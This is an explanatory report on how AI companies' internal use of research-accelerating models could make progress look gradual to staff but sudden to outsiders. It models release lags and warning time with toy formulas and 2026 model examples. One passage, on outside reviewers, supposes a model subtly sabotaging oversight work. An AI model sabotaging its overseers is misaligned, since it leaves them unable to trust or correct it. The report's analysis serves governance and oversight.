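# Automated AI research that is gradual inside a lab but sudden to outsiders

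## What does "gradual inside, sudden outside" mean?

"Gradual inside, sudden outside" describes the possibility that people inside an AI company see progress arrive in small steps, while regulators, the public and rival developers see it all at once. This could happen because AI companies use their newest models in their own research, often before anyone outside can use them.

Suppose an AI company gives its researchers a slightly better model every three weeks. Each one makes fewer coding mistakes or runs somewhat longer experiments without help, and no single change seems remarkable to the staff. After six such steps, the company releases a model to its customers, who compare it with the previous release from four months earlier and see the six steps as one. Suppose the better models then speed up the research, so that the next four months contain ten steps instead of six. Customers see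 a bigger jump at the next release, though the researchers again saw only small steps.

### The terms

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model by staff or systems of the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can use the model too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, used the term more narrowly, only for systems available exclusively to the developer. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, objected that this leaves out many models that customers can use but that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as generating training data. They would call a model that only its maker can use an "unreleased model". Their wider sense fits this report's question better, because a model keeps speeding up its maker's research after customers get it.

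Release means making a model available to customers or the public. In a limited release, the company gives access only to users it chooses.

AI research automation means AI systems doing work that human AI researchers and engineers did before, from writing code to choosing experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to every degree of automation, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole research process.

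A jump is a change that is large compared with what an observer expected from past evidence. The same change can therefore be a jump for a regulator and routine for an engineer. A gain's size alone doesn't determine whether it is a jump, because people can forecast a huge gain and be surprised by a modest one.

Chan and colleagues divide the work of building a new model into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results, and existing models now contribute something at each stage, most of all in coding. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held for guests including staff of leading AI companies. One machine-learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model does in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of an AI company described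 using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice settings in which a model learns by trial and reward, far more than he could have made alone. Models also filter training data and grade other models' answers. The next model then learns from better data with better methods, its makers use it for the same tasks, and the cycle repeats. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the software feedback loop. One pass takes about three months if the company trains a new top model from scratch, and much less if it only fine-tunes an existing one. Chips also limit the loop, since experiments need computing time no matter how quickly a model writes the code.

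### Continuous, slow, visible

People who call AI progress "gradual" can mean that it is continuous, that it is slow, or that others can see it happening. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Progress is continuous if each model is only a little better than the one before. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* defines discontinuous progress as a sudden change in capability, or in the rate at which capability grows. Continuous progress can still be very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each spot is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away, yet the face is too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses a forecast of fast progress that requires no large steps. The researcher Tom Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value,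 to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within a year after that.

Visibility is a separate matter because it depends on the observer. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside companies. Outsiders notice little until the resulting systems begin to operate in the world, and then the impact is suddenly very large. Inside the companies, progress could be smooth by every measure.

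People who expect progress to be gradual inside a lab and sudden outside it accept that progress is continuous, but deny that outsiders can see it. Their view requires progress to speed up, but not to reach any particular speed.

An episode from spring 2026 shows how hard it is to tell these apart from outside. Anthropic presented its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score devised by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The analyst reads the graph as showing a rise of about 8 points in those two months, a gain that had previously taken roughly six. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic had meanwhile used the model widely inside the company during the later stages of its development. But the analysis measures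 from one public date to the next, so it is equally consistent with staff seeing the 8 points arrive in pieces and with a single training run delivering most of them at once. Only the first would be gradual progress that looked sudden.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning runs like this.

1. AI companies put their newest models to work in their own research before they release them.
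2. Those models speed up the research, and better models speed it up more, so capabilities improve at a rising pace.
3. The rise is continuous: staff find each version a little better than the one before.
4. Outsiders learn what the newest models can do mainly when a company releases a model or publishes results, and such occasions do not become more frequent in step with the research.
5. Outsiders judge what is coming by what they have already seen.
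6. So the gain from one release to the next outgrows what outsiders expect, and they meet a jump where the staff met none.

Hardly anyone disputes that companies use new models before releasing them. Toner and colleagues found the practice common, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude" (quoted in Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

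The claim of a rising pace is much more contested. At the 2025 workshop, participants with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the matter, since each side interprets the data through its own assumptions about how AI research works. The independent evaluator METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and AP (2026) summarized the result as development around twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check that result.

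The delays that Forethought describes are some evidence that progress would be gradual inside the lab. If every pass through the loop takes weeks or months, progress cannot go from human level to far beyond it overnight. But delays alone don't guarantee small steps, because a three-month training run could still produce a model far better than its predecessor, which would be a sudden jump for the staff too. Small steps are likely because companies keep improving a model by fine-tuning it between the big runs, and staff can try each version as it is ready.

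The argument depends heavily on the premise about releases. If a lab doubled its pace and also released twice as often, each release would contain the same gain as before, and customers would notice only that releases came more often. The premise about expectations can also fail, if outsiders learn of the rising pace some other way and adjust their forecasts.

The steps don't require secrecy. Even if a company published everything it knew on the day of release, the delay alone would keep outsiders behind. Deliberate concealment would make the delay longer. The steps also don't require an "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's 1960s term for machines designing ever better machines and leaving human intelligence far behind. A moderate, sustained speed-up is enough for the argument to apply, although the size of the resulting jump depends on the size of the speed-up.

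### An exchange from 2025

The comments under *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, include a clear early statement of the argument. The post itself says a company could run an intelligence explosion in secret, and rates this as somewhat unlikely but plausible and concerning. It also acknowledges that companies rarely have internal models much better than their public ones, and mostly discusses why that might change.

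A commenter objected that the scenario seemed to imply a discontinuous jump, when regular acceleration was more likely. The author replied that the usefulness of AI systems would be "pretty 'continuous' inside AI companies and 'discontinuous' outside AI companies". The author argued that if companies keep releasing models about as often as they do now while capabilities accelerate, we should expect progress outside to become more discontinuous than it is now, and asked which part of this the commenter rejected.

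The commenter was unsure about the acceleration, but said that if capabilities accelerated "predictably and slowly", the change would presumably not feel very discontinuous. They added that a better AI is not necessarily more useful, since returns to intelligence often diminish.

The author and the commenter were partly answering different questions. The author concluded that progress would be *more* discontinuous than it is now. This follows from the two conditions, because more progress over the same number of releases means more progress per release. The commenter was asking whether anyone would be surprised. If every release brought a gain one tenth larger than the last, and everybody could see the series, forecasters would soon expect the growth. The steps would get larger, but there would be no jump in the sense defined above.

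So the conditional leads to a jump only if outsiders have poor evidence about the pace, or if the pace changes faster than a short record of releases can reveal. Both seem possible. Someone who sees three releases a year has very few points from which to tell a lasting change of pace from one unusually good model, whereas an engineer who tries a new version every few weeks has many more. But the commenter's word "predictably" is a real condition, and whether it holds depends largely on what companies tell people between releases.

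A new model may do customers' work only slightly better while making a large difference to research inside the lab. Outsiders would then notice no jump when it was released, and would miss the best sign that a bigger one was coming.

### The older dispute over takeoff

People were arguing about how fast AI would advance long before companies had research models worth keeping internal. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the dispute, begins with a 2008 blog debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expected gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with each invention building on the last, while Yudkowsky expected something far more abrupt.

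"Takeoff" is the transition of advanced AI from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. According to the research project AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs as slow if they last decades or centuries, moderate if they last months or years, and fast if they last minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead used economic output in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), defining a takeoff as slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At an ordinary 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be startling to live through.

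World output, which outsiders can see, responds to a lab's work only once people elsewhere use what the lab has made. Suppose a large company improves its models by small steps for three years and keeps the best ones for research, while the world economy grows at close to its usual rate. Then the company releases its latest model, and world output doubles within a year. Output had not doubled over an earlier four-year period, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test, even though nobody in the company saw a leap. But it is slow by his description at the start of *Takeoff speeds*, which contrasts a breakthrough within a small group (fast) with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy "or a large firm" (slow).

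Economic output can be a misleading measure of AI progress even if every company releases every model the day it is ready. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part starts small and speeds up, but it has no major effect on total output until AI is close to transforming everything. The technology therefore improves slowly, but its effect on GDP appears quickly.

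Christiano argues for a slow takeoff on the grounds that a cruder version of something is easier to build, and that a cruder version of general AI would have almost as big an impact as the finished one. The second claim assumes that people across the economy get to use the cruder version. If its makers keep it for their own research, its impact is on that research, and the rest of the world has less early experience to prepare it. To the objection that an advanced AI would improve itself rapidly, Christiano answered that a cruder AI would already have been improving itself, only more slowly. That is a good reason to expect continuity inside the lab, but it gives outsiders no warning unless somebody tells them that the cruder system exists and what it is doing.

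## How can a delay in release turn steady progress into a jump?

A lab that releases every model four months after its staff start using it leaves the public four months behind. How much that matters depends on how much progress the lab makes in four months. A toy calculation with made-up round numbers shows the relation.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Capability gains are better measured in *old months* than in calendar months, because a lab that speeds up makes more progress in each calendar month. One old month is the progress a lab made in a month before AI contributed much to research.

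The same capability gap represents fewer months when the leaders move faster, so the pace has to be fixed before converting a gap into months. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a growth rate of 15 points a year in its 2026 model of AI progress. At that rate, gaining 8 points would take more than six months.

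The calculation uses three quantities. The speed-up factor, *v*, is how many times faster capabilities improve than they did before AI contributed much to research, so a lab with *v* = 3 makes three months of progress at the old pace in each calendar month. The release lag, *L*, is the time from a model's wide internal deployment to its release. The release interval, *R*, is the time between successive releases. For now, all three stay constant and the lab improves its models smoothly.

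On release day the public gets the model that staff were using *L* months earlier. The lab has gained *vL* old months since then, so the capability gap is *vL*. The public's best model then stays the same for *R* months while the lab keeps improving its own, and the gap grows to *v*(*L* + *R*) just before the next release. That release gives the public *vR* old months of progress at once, which is what the lab gained over one release interval.

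With a lag of four months and an interval of two, the results in old months are:

| Speed-up factor *v* | Gain at each release | Gap on release day | Gap just before the next release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The middle row is close to METR's October 2026 estimate for Anthropic, but that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

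The bottom row is much further away than it looks, because *v* is easily confused with uplift, the number of times more work a researcher gets done with AI help. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why that fits a *v* of about 2. Capabilities grow with training compute as well as with better algorithms, so if only the algorithms improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing time for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that algorithmic speed-up, which is four to nine times. By the same rule, *v* = 10 would need an uplift of at least a hundred.

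If the pace changes, the gap on release day is the sum of everything the lab gained during the lag:

gap(*t*) = ∫ *v*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − *L* to *s* = *t*

On a graph of pace against time, the gap is the area under the last *L* months of the curve. If *v* climbs evenly from 2 to 4 during a four-month lag, the gap is 12 old months. Multiplying the lag by the lab's current pace would give 16, which is too high, and using the pace at the start of the lag would give 8, which is too low.

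Cotra thinks the pace could keep rising, although a faster lab uses up the easy improvements sooner, so uplift has to keep growing just to hold *v* at 2.

A forum commenter wrote in 2025 that the gap between the inside and the outside of AI companies could grow a lot "even if calendar-time deployment delays don't change", provided that AI sped up AI progress. In the table's terms, *L* can stay at four while the gap goes from 4 to 40. The commenter was responding to *The Game Board has been Flipped*, a January 2025 essay on AI governance that warned of a trend towards long periods of internal-only use. The commenter asked whether anyone had seen such a trend, and thought the periods had if anything been getting shorter.

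*How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post by Buck and Anders on the blog of the research group Redwood Research, applies the same idea to information. Buck guesses that joining a leading AI company would currently tell him about as much as seeing semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future. But this is, in the post's words, "not a constant-sized yardstick", because far more happens in the same two months when progress is faster.

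### A delay alone makes no jump

Suppose the lab releases each small improvement separately, exactly four months after staff get it. The public's progress curve then has the same shape as the lab's, shifted four months later. If the lab's pace doubles gradually between January and March, the public's pace doubles just as gradually between May and July. A customer comparing June's model with July's sees the same small improvement that staff saw between February's and March's.

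This is easy to miss because the gap can still be enormous. At *v* = 10 the public is 40 old months behind, which is a serious problem for anyone who has to make decisions about the newest systems. But outsiders don't see a bigger change from one month to the next than the staff did. They see a jump only if something also changes the shape of the curve between the lab and the public.

The most ordinary cause is that companies release models in steps. Suppose a lab has run at *v* = 1 for years, with the same four-month lag and two-month interval, and its pace doubles on 1 January. Customers get the usual gain of two old months on 1 March and again on 1 May, because staff were already using both of those models by 1 January. On 1 July the gain is four old months, twice the usual amount. By then the lab has advanced twelve old months since 1 January. A cautious observer might wait for a second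 gain of four, which arrives on 1 September, eight months after the pace doubled.

Outsiders faced a similar problem in 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had taken one step up with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept its old pace. He was sceptical of that reading, but he thinks it was only the scores of unreleased models that ruled it out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the process of AI systems building better AI systems.)

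When a lab waits longer between releases, each release contains more of its acceleration. If the lab's pace doubles every six months and it releases a model every two months, each gain is about 26 percent larger than the one before. A forecaster who expects each gain to equal the last will guess slightly too low each time. With six months between releases, each gain is twice the last, although the lab is accelerating at the same rate.

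A company can also lengthen the interval between releases by keeping one model for itself and releasing the next. At *v* = 2, skipping a generation raises the gain at the following release from 4 old months to 8, and the largest gap from 12 to 16.

Publishing test results can partly make up for this. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release but presented it six weeks after the AI Futures Project's date for its internal deployment. Buck and Anders point out that the published evaluations gave outside researchers some idea of what the model could do. For people who need to know about a model but not use it, the relevant *L* is the disclosure lag, the time from wide internal deployment to the day outsiders learn what the model can do.

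A growing lag makes a lab that is speeding up look slower than it is. Suppose the lab runs at *v* = 2 while its lag stretches from four months to eight over an eight-month period. At the start, the public is using what staff had four months earlier. At the end, it is using what staff had at the start. In eight months the public has therefore gained four calendar months of the lab's work, or eight old months, which is the old pace. A chart of public models would show no acceleration, while the gap between the lab and the public doubled from 8 old months to 16. If the company then returned to a four-month lag with a single release, the public would gain eight old months of progress in a day, as much as in the previous eight months.

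The lag can also be longer than the intelligence explosion itself. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* asks whether society would notice and reorient in time if an explosion lasted only a few months. If it lasts three months and the lag is four, the public gets the first model built during the explosion a month after it has ended. The releases could still form a smooth series, but the finished system could start to affect the world before any of them, because its maker can use it without releasing it.

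Forecasters disagree about how short this period could be. In its 2026 update, the AI Futures Project changed its simulations to reflect that a lab must train a model before it can benefit from better methods, which made very fast transitions less likely. One of the group's forecasters also set a six-month minimum for the transition in a quarter of his simulated futures, in case the model left out bottlenecks that take time however much AI labour is available. A four-month lag would still cover most of a six-month transition. When the transition ended, outsiders would be seeing a system from the end of its second month.

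### How much warning outsiders get

A regulator may care more about warning time than about the size of the gap. Warning time is the time between outsiders seeing the first sign of a dangerous capability and a lab having that capability.

Suppose a model first manages part of some dangerous task with an expert's help, and a model that can do all of it alone is *D* old months further on. The lab covers that distance in *D*/*v* calendar months. Outsiders see the first sign only after the lag, so

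warning time = *D*/*v* − *L*

With *D* = 24 old months and a lag of four months, the formula gives:

| Speed-up factor *v* | Months from first sign to dangerous capability, inside the lab | Warning time for outsiders, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | −1.6 |

At *v* = 10, outsiders see the first sign about seven weeks after the lab has the dangerous capability. As the lab speeds up, warning time shrinks by a larger proportion than development time, because the lag stays at four months. Going from *v* = 1 to *v* = 2 halves the development time but cuts the warning time by 60 percent.

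The table also tends to overstate the warning outsiders get. A sign that appears in the lab just too late for one release has to wait for the next, which can shorten the warning by up to another *R*. With releases every two months, the 8 months of warning at *v* = 2 become somewhere between 6 and 8. A rising pace shortens the warning more. If *v* is 2 when the sign appears and doubles every six months, the lab makes 24 months of progress at the old pace in about seven and a half months, which leaves outsiders three and a half months of warning. An official who knew the starting pace and assumed it would hold would have expected eight.

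The length of the warning depends heavily on *v*, which is uncertain. With the range that Lorica gives for Anthropic, the same formula gives almost 18 months of warning at the bottom and a little over 4 at the top. *D* is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows in advance how far an early sign is from the real thing. If *D* were 12 old months instead of 24, there would be only two months of warning at *v* = 2, and none at *v* = 3.

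Whether eight months of warning is enough depends on what an institution has to do in that time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks, or about two and a half months, with the company's cooperation. In the toy calculation, a review of that length would leave five and a half months at *v* = 2 to choose a response and carry it out. At *v* = 4 the warning would be two months, and the dangerous capability would exist before the reviewers had finished. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper, argues that the world would have to handle such challenges far faster than human institutions are designed to, without time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

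One mild warning has already come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. It published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July, which is close to the four-month lag in the toy example.

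### Would the lag stay the same?

The calculation so far assumes that the lag stays at four months however fast the lab moves. This is its weakest assumption, because the AI that speeds up research could also speed up preparations for a release.

Suppose the lag shrinks in exact proportion to the speedup, so that *L* = 4/*v*. The gap on release day then stays at 4 old months, but warning time still shrinks, to 20/*v*. That is 10 months at *v* = 2 and 2 months at *v* = 10. Warning time never falls below zero, but an agency that needs three months to act is still too late at *v* = 10.

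The release interval has to shrink as well. If the company releases a model only every two months, each release at *v* = 10 brings 20 months of progress at the old pace, and the gap reaches 24 such months just before the next release. So at *v* = 10, a company that shortened its safety checks but kept its release schedule would remove most of the gap, though the step at each release would be just as large.

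A proportional lag would also be very hard to achieve, because at *v* = 10 the company would have to do everything between internal deployment and release in 12 days.

Some of that work could go that fast, since AI can write the code for a test, run it and draft the documentation. But a safety test that checks how a model behaves over a month of use takes a month, and people have to read the results and argue about them. METR's 11 weeks included interviews with roughly 15 employees, and a higher *v* doesn't let people do more interviews in a day.

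Outside reviewers could use AI too, but *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* gives reasons to doubt that they would keep up. Oversight bodies may not have access to the newest models. Even if they did, they might not want help from a model that could be subtly sabotaging their work.

Legal deadlines are set in calendar time. Buck and Anders mention SB 53, a California law under which companies report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from internally deployed models. The reporting cycle affects the disclosure lag, not the release lag. Three calendar months contain 3 months of progress at the old pace when *v* = 1 and 30 when *v* = 10, so a cycle that kept reports fairly current when the legislature chose it could later produce reports on models several generations old.

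A more realistic lag therefore has a part that never shrinks and a part that does. Suppose one of the four months is fixed and the other three shrink in proportion to *v*. The three cases compare as follows, with gaps in old months and warnings in calendar months:

| How the lag behaves | Gap on release day, *v* = 2 | Gap on release day, *v* = 10 | Warning, *v* = 2 | Warning, *v* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
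| Stays at four months | 8 | 40 | 8 | −1.6 |
| One month fixed, the rest shrinks | 5 | 13 | 9.5 | 1.1 |
| All of it shrinks | 4 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

At *v* = 2 the warning is between 8 and 10 months however the lag behaves. Most of the fall from 20 months happens because the lab reaches the dangerous capability sooner, and no change in release practice can undo that. At *v* = 10, whether outsiders get any warning depends on how the lag behaves.

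A company partly chooses how long it waits to release a model, and that choice may depend on *v*. Buck and Anders think that competition currently pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. They expect that a company could wait longer if it pulled ahead because its AIs were speeding up its research, since a company sure of its lead is under less pressure to release. The lab with the highest *v* could then also have the longest release lag, *L*. At *v* = 4, a lab would make as much progress in six months as it used to make in 24, so a six-month lag would remove all the warning that outsiders could have had over those 24 months.

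## How long do AI companies use models before the public gets them?

The toy calculation used a release lag of four months for convenience. Measuring a real lag requires knowing when a company's staff in general could first use a model and when the public could. Companies announce the public date but often leave out the internal one. Many published figures therefore start from some other event, such as the end of training, and comparing figures with different starting points is misleading.

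The disclosure lag depends on when outsiders learn what a model can do, which can be long before its release. Epoch AI lists 20 December 2024 as the date OpenAI published o3 and 16 April 2025 as its release date, so outsiders knew about o3 for almost four months before they could use it.

### Three older cases

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck counts about seven months between the end of pretraining for OpenAI's GPT-4 and its public release in March 2023. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. The company then has to train the model to follow instructions and test it, and most staff have little use for the model until that work is done. Wide internal deployment of GPT-4 therefore probably began less than seven months before its release.

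Buck counts ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. He measures from November 2023, when OpenAI already had a project called Q*, to September 2024, when it released a preview version. Wide internal use probably began well after Q* did, because engineers can't do their daily work with an early research project. But OpenAI may have had Q* before November 2023, so outsiders may have been more than ten months behind on the idea. Buck considers this way of training models very important for their capabilities, and OpenAI was at first secretive about it.

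In the third case, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. He didn't make clear which of two versions he meant. Epoch AI dates their releases to 20 June and 22 October 2024, so the time from training to release was about two to five months if he meant the first version, and six to nine months if he meant the second. His statement doesn't show when staff began to use the model.

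### Dates for 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety checks on a new top model before staff in general could use it. Such a check gives wide internal use a definite start, which a company can date if it chooses.

| Model | Wide internal use began | Public learned what it can do | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | 7 April | None |
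| Claude Fable 5 | | 9 June | 9 June, as Mythos 5 | 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | | 3 September | 3 September | Within days of 3 September |

An empty cell marks an unknown date, and the table leaves out Google's Gemini 4 models.

Internal use came before release for the two models with empty cells as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 includes examples of staff using Mythos 5 in their work. (A system card is the document in which a company reports a new model's abilities and risks.)

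The internal deployment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the order of events but no dates. OpenAI first tightened its controls on training and testing after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Soon afterwards it concluded that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI then encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored everything Astra did with software tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. It let staff in general use Astra as a coding agent only after a period of restricted use and alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its makers intend. OpenAI later based its monitoring of customers' use on the internal system. These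 steps must have taken some time, which could have been weeks or months.

The Next Web (2026) reported that the model's hacking ability had also caused OpenAI to delay the release earlier in the year. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave selected organisations access on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers "in the coming days". OpenAI had announced only earlier that week that the release was near, so for most outsiders the disclosure lag was almost as long as the release lag.

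Anthropic still had unreleased models in the autumn, the ones whose scores Mowshowitz took as evidence of acceleration.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to June

Mythos Preview has the fullest record. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports early signs in training that it would be very capable. Before giving it to staff in general, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment to make sure it wouldn't damage the company's own systems. This was the company's first such review before an internal deployment. Staff got an early version on 24 February.

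Tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic decided against a general release largely because attackers could use that skill as well as defenders, though its written safety policy didn't require the decision. A few outsiders had access to the model before the public heard of it. METR tested an early version in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and Anthropic also gave the model to other testers, including government organisations.

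Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after staff got the model. It was the first time the company had published one for a model it wasn't making generally available. Organisations that maintain important software got access for cybersecurity work only. Buck puts the wait for results at one month, but the dates in the card make it six weeks. If outsiders always learned about new models after six weeks, the warning time in the earlier example would be about ten and a half months at *v* = 2, instead of eight.

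Ordinary customers got Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. Epoch AI's index scores Opus 4.7 less than one point above Opus 4.6, while Anthropic's own version of the index put Mythos Preview about 8 points above Opus 4.6. The two versions use different sets of tests, so the comparison is rough. Still, a customer who judged Anthropic's progress by the models on sale would have seen almost none on this measure while staff were working with a far stronger model.

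On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 is the same trained model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but with extra safeguards. Customers had waited 15 weeks for a model of the class that staff got in February. The release lag of Fable 5 itself may have been shorter, but the 15 weeks are a better measure of how long the public went without an ability that staff already had.

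Even then, customers didn't get all of it. Fable 5 runs with classifiers that detect requests on certain topics, including cybersecurity. When one triggers in Anthropic's apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's tests of writing exploits, Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8 but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. So in June, the hacking ability available to ordinary customers was still well below Mythos Preview's, with no date for catching up.

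Another classifier covers the development of frontier AI, such as building the software for pretraining or designing AI chips. Anthropic says it worries that help with this work might speed up developers who lack matching safeguards, and it expects the classifier not to affect the vast majority of AI research. A competitor that wants to use Fable 5 to build its next model gets help from a weaker model instead. The public release date therefore overstates how far rivals have caught up in work that speeds up AI research.

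Anthropic's page for a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, still warns of risks in making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available.

### Two estimates

Since companies rarely publish both dates, people who follow them closely have made guesses. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, guessed that three to nine months typically pass between the moment "when a frontier capability first exists" and its announcement to the public. He did so in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is for him an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.)

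Kokotajlo's interval ends with an announcement, like the disclosure lag defined above, but it starts earlier because a capability exists before staff in general can use it. He listed no cases, and the essay had been in draft for about a year, so his range may describe 2024 as much as 2025. GPT-4's seven months fall within his range, and o1's ten fall just outside it. Mythos Preview would fit only if Anthropic had the capability by 7 January, seven weeks before staff in general got the model. That is possible, since the first signs of it appeared during training.

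He also predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would try to keep it secret for longer, with only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff knowing what the newest systems could do. Companies might not want to do that, or be able to, but the prediction shows a problem with measuring the lag from wide internal deployment. If a company gives its best research model to three teams for six months and then to the rest of its staff, the measurement starts six months late. The measured lag could be short even though the model had been speeding up research all along.

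The other estimate comes from Buck Shlegeris, who valued an insider's knowledge at 2.5 months of foresight. He considered how many months ahead a crystal ball would have to see to be as useful as a job at a leading AI company for learning things that help AI go well. The AI company staff he asked gave similar answers.

This number can't stand in for *L* in the formulas because it combines things that outsiders learn late, things they learn at once and things they never learn. Buck thinks the most important inside knowledge is how companies train their models to be safe and how they deal with problems, and a release reveals little of that. He ranks knowledge of capabilities second and knowledge of new algorithms last. He thinks staff now learn about capabilities only slightly sooner than outsiders do.

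The figure also varies from person to person. Buck regularly talks to researchers at the companies and hears rumours, so a legislator who relies on newspapers is probably much further behind than he is. Company employees know mainly about their own employer and have to wait for news of its rivals. Buck estimates that a technical employee is more than halfway from what an outside researcher like him knows to what the company's CEO knows, but the leadership still knows a good deal that the employee doesn't.

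His examples also suggest that staff can be surprised by a jump. The public reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it. Employees at American AI companies could not watch the Chinese company DeepSeek develop its V3 model, which was better than many of them had expected. An engineer may see every step of their own company's models and still misjudge what effect a model will have once it is released, or what a rival is about to release.

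### Competition and the length of the lag

Buck thinks competition has shortened the time between building a model and releasing it. When OpenAI had a large lead, it could keep GPT-4 for months with little risk of losing customers. Its lead has since shrunk considerably, and Buck doubts that it could now "sit on a leading model for seven months". A company with close rivals risks losing sales if it waits, because one of them may release an equally good model first.

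The pace of releases fits this account. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with four models in between, or one release every seven or eight weeks. Anthropic released a new Opus model about every 12 weeks over a similar period. But frequent releases don't prove that the lag between internal use and public release is short. A company could release a model every seven weeks and still give its staff each one seven months early, by keeping about four unreleased models in internal use at any time. Competition discourages this, because every one of those models would be better than what the company was selling.

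Competitors also narrow the gap between a lab's staff and the public by releasing their own models. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI scores about two points above Opus 4.7. That difference is within the margin of error, but if it is real, then without Anthropic releasing anything, outsiders got a model closer to what its staff had.

Buck expects this pressure to ease if one company pulls clearly ahead. The models that company uses for its own research could then get further and further ahead of the ones it sells. If so, the lag is shortest while several companies are level, and lags measured during such a period may be a poor guide to the period that matters most for the argument.

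In 2026, Mythos Preview and Astra reached the public late or not at all, even though competition was strong. In each case the reason given was the model's hacking ability. If later models are even more dangerous, the lag could grow without any company having a clear lead.

Outsiders may also learn less from quick releases than they used to. Buck points out that companies increasingly sell finished products, such as coding agents and research assistants, instead of plain access to a model. Users of these products often can't tell what the underlying model is doing. He thinks companies have a reason to continue, since finished products probably earn higher margins. The release lag could then stay short while outsiders take longer to find out what a new model can do.

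### Why the open-weight gap is a different measure

Epoch AI found a four-month gap between the best open-weight and closed models. It compares models from different developers and dates them by release, so the figure excludes the time a closed model spends in internal use. The gap is therefore not a measure of the release lag, though it happens to equal the lag in the toy calculation.

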